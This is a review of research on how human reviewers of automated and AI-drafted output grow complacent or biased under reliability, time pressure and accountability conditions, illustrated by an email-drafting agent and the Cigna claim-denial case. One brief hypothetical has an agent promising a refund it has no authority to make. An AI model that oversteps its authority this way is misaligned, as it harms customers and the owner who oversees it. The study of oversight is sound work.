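Reviewers can partly protect themselves by looking hardest for the most serious faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. An owner who knows that a wrong price is the agent's worst possible mistake may therefore still look hardest for the mistakes they see most often.

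## How reliance on automation displaces checking

In most of the search experiments, people had only a picture to examine. Someone reviewing drafts also has the agent's answer, and relying on it is quicker than working out their own.

Psychologists use two terms for this kind of reliance, and one careless approval can be an example of both. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. The owner of the furniture workshop would be complacent if, after two hundred good drafts, they stopped opening the emails that the drafts answer even though the agent still gets prices wrong. Automation bias, which Chen and colleagues suspected in doctors who edited AI drafts, means letting the system's output replace one's own search for evidence when making a decision. For example, when a customer asks what last month's quote was, the owner might accept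 the figure in the draft instead of looking up the quote.

Either habit can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't report it. Suppose the agent also lists the messages that need a reply, but it leaves off a customer's message about a cracked chair leg, and the owner never answers. In a commission error, the person does something wrong because the system recommended it. The owner commits one by approving the reply that says $1,420 even though the quote for $1,240 is open in another window.

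Reviewing each draft before it is sent mainly risks commission errors, since every draft is in effect a recommendation to send it. Omission errors become more likely when the agent also chooses what the reviewer sees, or marks the drafts it rates as doubtful. The reviewer may then assume that an unmarked draft is fine.

### Watching an aid that seldom changes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simple PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

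Participants caught 82% of the automated routine's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the routine, and they caught nearly every failure however reliable it was.

The second experiment shows that the failures were easy enough to see. The rarity of failures doesn't explain the gap well either, because the varying routine alternated between high and low reliability, while the constant condition included both reliable and unreliable routines. Most likely, people with other work to do looked at the gauges less once the routine became predictable. That is a fairly sensible way to divide attention, since a glance at a routine that never changes seldom reveals anything new.

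In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once, early or late in the session. People who had other tasks were less likely to notice the failure than people who only monitored, and they missed it more often when it came late. Anthropic's testers, who also saw only one dangerous command each, showed the same pattern.

An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone found no complacency. Participants watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, some with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The aid failed once early and once late, and people who had it noticed the conflicts about as reliably as people who didn't. The participants had no other task, so the result fits the second 1993 experiment, and it also means that having an aid is not enough to make people stop checking.

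### Missing what the aid misses and doing what it says

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who did the same work without one. The 80 students in the first study each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

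Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. One person followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated as the difference between the other two.

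| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that the aid got wrong or missed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. If people kept responding at the same rates, the aid would stop being worth using once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, so the break-even failure rate would be lower if the aid tended to fail on the events that mattered most.

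Someone who always followed the aid without checking the instruments would have got 88 events right. The people who had both the aid and perfectly accurate instruments averaged only 88.7, because they caught some of the aid's mistakes but made nearly as many of their own on events it had handled correctly.

Participants underestimated the aid's reliability. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, so overestimating the aid's reliability can't fully explain their errors.

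When Skitka compared participants with one another, those who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.44. (Skitka states the reverse in the discussion, but this contradicts the paper's own table.) Participants who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. However, they answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

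It is also unclear what people did with the attention they saved. Those with the aid did not follow the moving target any better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult.

### Attention as a common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews this research and proposes that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. In their model, how much attention a person gives to the evidence behind an automated output depends on the person's attitudes and habits, how reliable and consistent the system is, and what else needs doing. A person may stop looking at the evidence altogether, or may look at it without taking it in, as several programmers in Dissanayake's study did when they had proof of a defect on the screen and didn't recognise it.

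When a person skips a check and the system turns out to be right, checking seems less necessary, so they check less. This continues until the system fails. Noticing the failure should make them more careful, but someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice it, and an unnoticed failure looks like another success. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible output from agents without evaluating it thoroughly, and recognised these lapses only afterwards.

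Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail a study by Dratsch and colleagues that supports the conclusion about experts. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

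| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the effect larger.

In Skitka's second study, people who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias is therefore too sweeping.

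Some evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested specialists on tasks that matched their real work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge. Three studies of specialists doing realistic tasks did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The workshop owner, who knows the furniture and the customers, is more like these specialists than like the online workers.

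### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a label for what happened, not a cause of it. For example, an investigator says that a pilot missed a failure because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is the miss itself. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, made the related point that someone watching several instruments can look at each one exactly as often as they should and still be looking elsewhere when one fails, so a miss doesn't prove that they checked too little.

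The same objection applies to "rubber stamping". To show that an owner who approved a wrong price was complacent, an investigator would need a record of checking that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as how often the owner opened the old quote. The investigator would also need a standard for how often the owner should have opened it, given how often the agent is wrong and what a mistake costs. Lijo's formula for the best checking time is one attempt at such a standard.

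The attentional model partly answers the objection, because researchers can measure attention by tracking eye movements or the information people open. But the model includes so many influences that it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it, and it doesn't predict how far a particular reviewer's catch rate will fall.

Recent research on AI has a similar gap. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used AI systems that sometimes gave false information. Nearly all measured whether people relied on the answer, but few directly measured whether they doubted it or tried to verify it. Someone who checks badly can therefore get the same score as someone who doesn't check at all.

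### People checking what a language model wrote

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task quite close to checking a draft against its source. Each person judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could consult the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had selected from it, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

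The table gives the results. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Selected passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
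| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ reliably between the groups, so those figures alone would have made the explanations look harmless. Estimated sensitivity hardly differed either, with *d'* between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups. But the estimated criterion, *c*, differed greatly, at about 0.4 with the full article and 1.2 with the explanation. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever answer they saw.

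People who saw the explanations had some reason to trust them. They couldn't open the article, and the instructions said a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the researchers had asked that model to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. An agent that attaches reasons to its own draft could mislead a reviewer in a similar way. The groups differed little on short answers, such as the location of a study, and much more on lists and summaries.

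A clearer display can also raise confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

In a larger experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a figure said to come from an AI. Participants caught 82% of errors where the figure was garbled, for example by confusing two digits, and 77% of errors where it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the rules about which emissions count.

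The 82% is encouraging for anyone worried about confusing $1,420 with $1,240, because these people had the source directly above the figure. They also did not simply defer to the AI, since only 21% accepted its correct suggestion for one difficult table.

Requiring people to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure made them miss more errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who didn't have to enter anything. People with a favourable attitude towards AI missed more errors than sceptics did, but rejected correct figures less often.

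The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The findings about effort and attitudes fit that description. But no participant did the task without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the misses came from relying on the AI and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

Reviewers may also leave an AI's text alone because it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to edit abstracts of scientific papers for a mock conference, with rewards designed to make them edit seriously. People had written some of the abstracts, and a language model had written the others. Editors who weren't told which was which made fewer edits to the AI's abstracts, often because they found them more readable. They can't have been deferring to a machine,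 since they didn't know which abstracts it had written.

When the editors knew the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less. Other researchers then judged the edited abstracts, and their decisions did not depend on who had written the original, so the light editing may have been appropriate. The experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show whether polished text also hides factual mistakes.

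### Experiments that find little bias or too much distrust

Some recent experiments found that people seldom followed bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, their revisions crossed the 25% threshold only 67 times. In 29 of those cases the expert corrected a mistake, and in 38 the expert replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. However, the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

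*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. It measured only commission errors, because participants had no chance to notice problems the AI had not raised.

A clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in real clinics, but a doctor could follow one wrong suggestion in fifty without changing the notes enough for the classifier to detect.

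People can also distrust a tool that works. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who expected the success rate they had just seen, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

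People therefore undervalued the most reliable version by far the most, though some may have doubted their own ability to instruct it. They also reacted weakly to errors. Four more failures in ten attempts should have reduced the bid by 20 cents but reduced it by only 6. In the study by Beck and colleagues, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no detectable difference to how people handled the next seven. Both results fit poorly with the attentional model's claim that failures restore caution. However, Anthis measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people check it, and Beck's participants could not learn from early errors they failed to recognise.

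### Approving drafts between other tasks

In the 1993 experiment, people with only one task caught nearly every failure, while those with competing tasks stopped checking and caught a third. The simulator's other tasks never paused, so every look at the gauges took attention away from steering. The workshop owner approves most drafts between other jobs, but a draft can wait until the owner has time to read it. An owner who puts down the sander to read a reply has only one task for that minute. An owner who approves a reply on a phone while a customer is talking is closer to the people who caught a third of the failures.

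Reviewing drafts as a single task would probably still not bring the owner's catch rate close to 100%. The simulator's participants only had to notice a malfunction on a screen already in front of them, whereas the owner has to look up the old quote, and that effort is a reason to accept the draft's figure instead. Beck's participants had the source on the same screen, which may be why they caught most of the garbled figures.

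The effect of constant reliability probably carries over too, because an email agent's reliability is likely to seem constant. The simulator's routine changed every ten minutes, often enough for people to learn that they had to keep checking, whereas an agent's maker may replace the underlying model every few months. An owner used to approving drafts might not notice that a new version handles discounts badly until a customer complains.

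The owner is more likely to make omission errors with mail that the agent never drafts a reply to than with the drafts themselves. Skitka's participants missed about 40% of the events that the aid failed to announce, even though a gauge on the screen showed each one. An owner who works only from the agent's list sees no sign of the missing mail unless they open the inbox.

People may also be less likely to accept an AI's mistakes if they form their own answer before seeing the AI's. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimate first, and they seldom abandoned a right answer. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while judging each mammogram, and wrong suggestions misled most of them. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the order made the difference. But approve-before-send review resembles the radiologists' task, because the owner usually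 reads the agent's reply before deciding what the answer should be.

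## How time pressure and workload shape checking

At 240 words a minute, an owner who stops work to read a 150-word draft needs only 37.5 seconds, but reading a hundred such drafts takes 62.5 minutes. Looking up quotes and delivery dates to check them takes more time.

Checking drafts uses up some of the time the agent saves. Suppose the owner needs four minutes to answer a message unaided, including reading it and looking up the facts. A hundred replies would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. An owner who only reads the agent's drafts saves more than five and a half hours. If the owner also reads each customer's message (25 seconds for 100 words) and spends a minute per message looking up the facts, the saving falls to about three and a quarter hours. That is still a large saving, but an owner who approves everything unread saves the whole 6 hours and 40 minutes.

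The time saved can be much smaller. The New York hospital staff saved only about 24 seconds per reply by starting from an AI draft, so another half-minute of checking on each would have made replying slower than it was without the drafts.

Workload also limits how many faults a reviewer can catch. An owner with half an hour a day for approvals can give 20 drafts 90 seconds each, but 100 drafts only 18 seconds each, less than half the time it takes to read one. If the owner reads 48 of the 100 properly, catches 70% of the faults in those and approves the rest unread, they catch about 34% of all faults. Even an owner who stays as alert as on the first day would need more time, fewer drafts or a good way of choosing which 48 to read to do better.

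### When reading a draft pays

Reading a draft costs something every time but helps only when the draft is faulty and the reader notices. Write *p* for the chance that the draft is faulty, *q* for the chance that reading it reveals the fault, *L* for the loss if the fault goes out instead of being corrected, and *k* for the cost of reading. Without reading, the expected loss is *pL*. With reading, it is *k* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Reading is therefore worthwhile when

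*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*.

Lijo's model gives the best amount of time to spend checking, while this simpler rule determines only whether the owner should open the draft. Suppose reading and a quick look-up take 90 seconds and the owner's time is worth $40 an hour, so *k* is $1. If this check catches 70% of faults, the loss at which it becomes worthwhile depends on the agent's reliability and how busy the owner is.

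| Cost of reading | 2% of drafts faulty | 0.2% of drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| $1, on a quiet afternoon | $71 | $714 |
| $5, with customers waiting | $357 | $3,571 |

When the agent becomes ten times as reliable, a mistake has to do ten times as much harm to justify reading the draft. When customers are waiting, the harm has to be greater still, because the owner has a better use for the time. An owner who skips drafts on a busy day may therefore be making a reasonable choice.

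### Why sensible skipping can still go wrong

To apply the rule, the owner must know *L*, which is often impossible without reading the draft. Suppose a fault would cost $20 in any of 990 drafts and $5,000 in any of another ten. The average cost of a fault is just under $70, slightly below the $71 threshold for an agent that gets 2% of drafts wrong. Reading all 1,000 drafts would cost $1,000 and prevent about $977 of losses, so an owner who treats them all alike does best to read none.

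An owner who could pick out the ten expensive drafts would spend $10 on reading them and prevent $700 of losses. Even if sorting all the drafts cost 10 cents each, the owner would still save about $590 overall.

Sorting drafts by how much harm a mistake could do works when something visible marks the risky ones, such as a large order or a new customer. But a reply that says only "Yes, that's fine" looks harmless until the owner reads the question, which was whether the varnish is safe for a baby's cot. Sometimes the mistake itself makes a draft risky. A routine delivery note could contain a promise of a full refund that the agent has no authority to make, and an owner who skips delivery notes because mistakes in them usually do little harm would miss it.

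### Following advice in a hurry

In experiments, time pressure usually makes people rely more on automated advice, which can help or hurt them depending on how good the advice is. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, and their overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it was not.

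People can do better with less time when the aid they use is usually right. In the follow-up experiment, *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, the aid was right 95% of the time, so somebody who always agreed with it would be wrong only 5% of the time. Somebody with more time to think may overrule it and be wrong more often.

Pressure can improve overall accuracy and still lower the catch rate, so researchers have to report results separately for cases where the advice is wrong.

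*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. All the information was on the screen, but working through the rules took effort. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered, while others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. For another group, the format varied at random between these two and no advice.

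Two on-screen clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the time left in the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turning orange and then red as time ran out. People could take longer.

In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. The table shows their averages, first without clocks and then with them. An answer scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an adequate one and 0 for a wrong one.

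| When the advice appeared | Seconds per alien | Inferior or wrong advice followed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 → 44 | n/a | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Before the person answered | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| After the person answered | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| A mix of all three | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% | 0.73 → 0.73 |

When people saw the advice first, as a reviewer of drafts does, time pressure raised the share of bad recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller changes in the other two groups could easily be. However, half of the bad recommendations were adequate medicines, so some of these people had settled for a passable answer rather than missed a harmful one.

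Under time pressure, people with AI advice accepted more bad recommendations, but their average score barely changed because they also followed plenty of good advice. People without any advice lost much more accuracy. AI advice therefore protected people from the effects of haste on average, but the increase in bad recommendations accepted can't be seen in the average scores.

Working faster also meant handling more cases. At these average speeds, a person who saw the advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the clocks and 29 with them. Their total score would rise from about 12 to 22, while the number of inferior or wrong recommendations they followed would rise from about 2.6 to 6.9. The extra speed is worthwhile when mistakes are minor, but it could be terrible for a workshop whose occasional mistake costs $5,000.

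### When pressure did not increase reliance

In Swaroop's first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice first followed 51% of the inferior or wrong recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Alternating between blocks with and without clocks may have hidden the effect of time pressure. Once people had worked under pressure, they stayed fast when the clocks disappeared, so the blocks without clocks no longer showed how people work when unhurried. If the same thing happens with email, an owner who learns to skim during a busy December might keep skimming in January. That is a large extrapolation from an experiment with five-minute blocks, but it would be easy to check because the log records how long each draft stays open.

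Time pressure can also make people rely on an AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people always gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and shortening the time to reconsider usually reduced it. A plausible explanation is that hurried people keep whatever answer is already in place, which in these experiments was their own. In an approval dialog, the agent's draft is already in place, so the same tendency would lead the owner to click "Send".

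The pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* fits this explanation less well. Its experts also made their own estimates first, but under time pressure they shifted slightly further from those towards the AI's. Their average reliance on the AI, measured by this shift, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The comparison included only 28 experts, and because the measure combines shifts towards right and wrong advice, it doesn't show that pressure made them miss more errors.

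People can also use a tool more often without changing how they work. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), participants used planning software to match missiles to missions, under time limits that tightened towards the end. They used the automation more under pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change detectably.

Researchers sometimes treat the effect of time pressure on reliance as more settled than the evidence supports. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a programming task and another 20 people four hours. It argues that a valid measure should be higher for the one-hour group because there is "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. It cites Swaroop's study among other works, but only one of that study's two experiments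 found a clear increase. Because the test assumes the effect, a higher score in the one-hour group would be little evidence that the effect is real.

There is less evidence about writing. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Those who spent little time writing were more influenced by the assistant. But they chose how long to spend, so they may have hurried because they had no strong opinion to defend. To find out how haste affects the review of drafts, researchers would have to randomly assign people to long or short queues and plant the same errors in both.

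### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off enormous numbers of claim denials. A system called PxDx compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it, and marks the claim for denial if they don't match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches.

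Company documents showed that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 37.5 seconds per claim, the time it takes to read a 150-word email, the work would have taken more than 3,100 hours. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

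Nobody can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were rubber stamping. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. By his account, the process never required the doctors' attention, so the rubber stamping was not the result of their attention fading over thousands of cases.

Muney's explanation is close to the rule for when reading is worthwhile. Having a nurse and a doctor process a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. PxDx gave it a cheap way to deny those claims instead, still without review. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about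 $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

The calculation leaves out most of the cost of a wrong denial because the patient bears it. One patient, himself a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna upheld the denial on appeal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so it would keep the money in most of the cases it got wrong. This example doesn't show whether reviewers check more when they bear the loss themselves.

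The doctors' speed proves that they weren't checking the denials, but the reporting doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 were wrong. A simple comparison of codes might be right nearly every time, in which case careful reading would have changed few decisions.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was wrong to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) called PxDx a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for common, relatively cheap procedures. Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. The review takes place after treatment, so the company argues that PxDx denies nobody care. PxDx denials make up about 1% of Cigna's claims, according to Fierce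 Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*.

PxDx is not a language model, and denying payment is different from denying treatment. But the simplicity of the software that sorted the claims doesn't make a doctor's signature on a batch of 50 better evidence that the doctor reviewed them.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under Cigna's insurance plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the system met this condition. The judge rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also wrote that a doctor who spends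 an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even provide oversight.

The allegations remain unproven, because a court at that stage assumes that most of the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. The judge also dismissed much of the case. None of the six plaintiffs had shown which terms of their plans entitled them to the benefits they wanted, though they could amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict it.

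In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the allegations about 1.2-second reviews. It admitted using PxDx to speed up payment and to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

The court has not yet decided the case. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed on behalf of a class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the lawyers in both cases are sharing witness interviews.

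### Speed targets for people who do read

A reviewer who opens every file can also be pressured to stop. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the case of Debby Day, who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said she kept finding mistakes in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one file, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which prevented an almost certain denial.

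Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Day said her bosses put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. This is one former employee's account, but any office with approval queues could have the same problem. A manager can see in the log that one reviewer takes three times as long as a colleague, but not that the slower reviewer stopped a wrong price from reaching a customer.

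## Whether personal stakes keep reviewers attentive

Unlike the Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches, the owner of the furniture workshop bears the consequences of approving a bad message. Replies to customers go out under the owner's name, a wrong price can lose the workshop money or goodwill, and the owner may remember what the customer ordered. One argument is that someone in this position should be more attentive than a hired monitor or Anthropic's paid testers, who had no project of their own to lose.

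The 12 AI users in the preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that they adjusted their checking to the stakes. One said that for a high-priority task, "I will not directly use the output the AI gives me." Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, worries that people who use automated aids stop feeling accountable for the result, and asks how designers could prevent this. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, calls accountability a promising tool for getting people to engage with automation.

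"Stakes" can mean losing reputation or money, legal liability, or having to justify a decision to someone. An employee who approves a wrong price may have to explain it to a manager but lose no money, while a sole owner may lose $180 and not have to explain it to anyone.

The argument also combines motive with knowledge. An owner who has forgotten last month's quote can't spot a wrong price by caring more. If owners catch more errors than hired testers, their knowledge may be the reason.

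Personal stakes could raise the share of errors reviewers catch without stopping that share from falling over time. A reviewer who slips from 80% to 60% does better than one who slips from 50% to 30%, but both have lost 20 points. Most experiments on stakes last a single session and compare average performance, so they provide little evidence about what happens over months.

### Having to explain a decision

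Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to have to explain one's decisions to someone. Wilkins distinguishes it from responsibility, the obligation to do a task. The owner is responsible for every reply but may never have to explain why they approved one.

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, this accountability reduced omission errors (missing what the automated aid missed) and commission errors (following its wrong advice), and improved overall performance. The benefit came from making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. There was plenty of room for improvement, since Skitka's NASA students, who didn't have to justify themselves, followed most of the wrong directives.

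It probably matters what people have to answer for. Being accountable for speed, as Debby Day was at Cigna, could easily reduce checking.

Another experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Wilkins cites it, too, as evidence that accountability reduces errors, but points out that in past studies the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure. Participants may have worked harder because that person was in the room, and people approving email rarely have an authority figure present.

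To remove that influence, Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer agent while no authority figure was present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed reliably in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which describes an experiment of the same size and much the same design, reports that the accountable players shared more with the agent and took more time.

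These results suggest that accountability can work at a distance, but sharing more with an AI partner is different from catching its mistakes. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because people who are told that nobody is recording their results have an unusually good reason to relax. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, which is what an office with a daily approval queue most needs to know.

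### Which kinds of accountability improve thinking

In 1999, Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability and concluded that only certain kinds make people think more carefully. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It also works best when that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how the decision was made.

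People who learn that they must justify a decision only after committing to it may use their effort to defend it. If they know the listener's opinion, they can simply adopt it. Wilkins describes an experiment by Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their stance to someone with a different position either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views.

Ordinary email meets few of these conditions. The owner usually reads the agent's answer before forming their own. Most customers never ask for an explanation, and one who complains about a wrong price wants the right price, not an account of how the owner checked the draft.

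Accountability often has little effect, even in experiments designed to produce one. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly improve people's moral judgements. The paper cites a meta-analysis in which the effects varied widely with who demanded the explanation and whether people had to justify their ratings or only put their names to them. It also cites a meta-analysis that concluded that accountability alone is not a powerful motivator of better performance. An email signature identifies the sender but doesn't require them to justify anything, so the studies of justification may overstate the effect of a signature.

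### Pilots who felt accountable

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots flew simulated flights with automated aids. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information and made fewer errors. The students showed the same association. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports this association in two groups, but the papers share four authors and may describe the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

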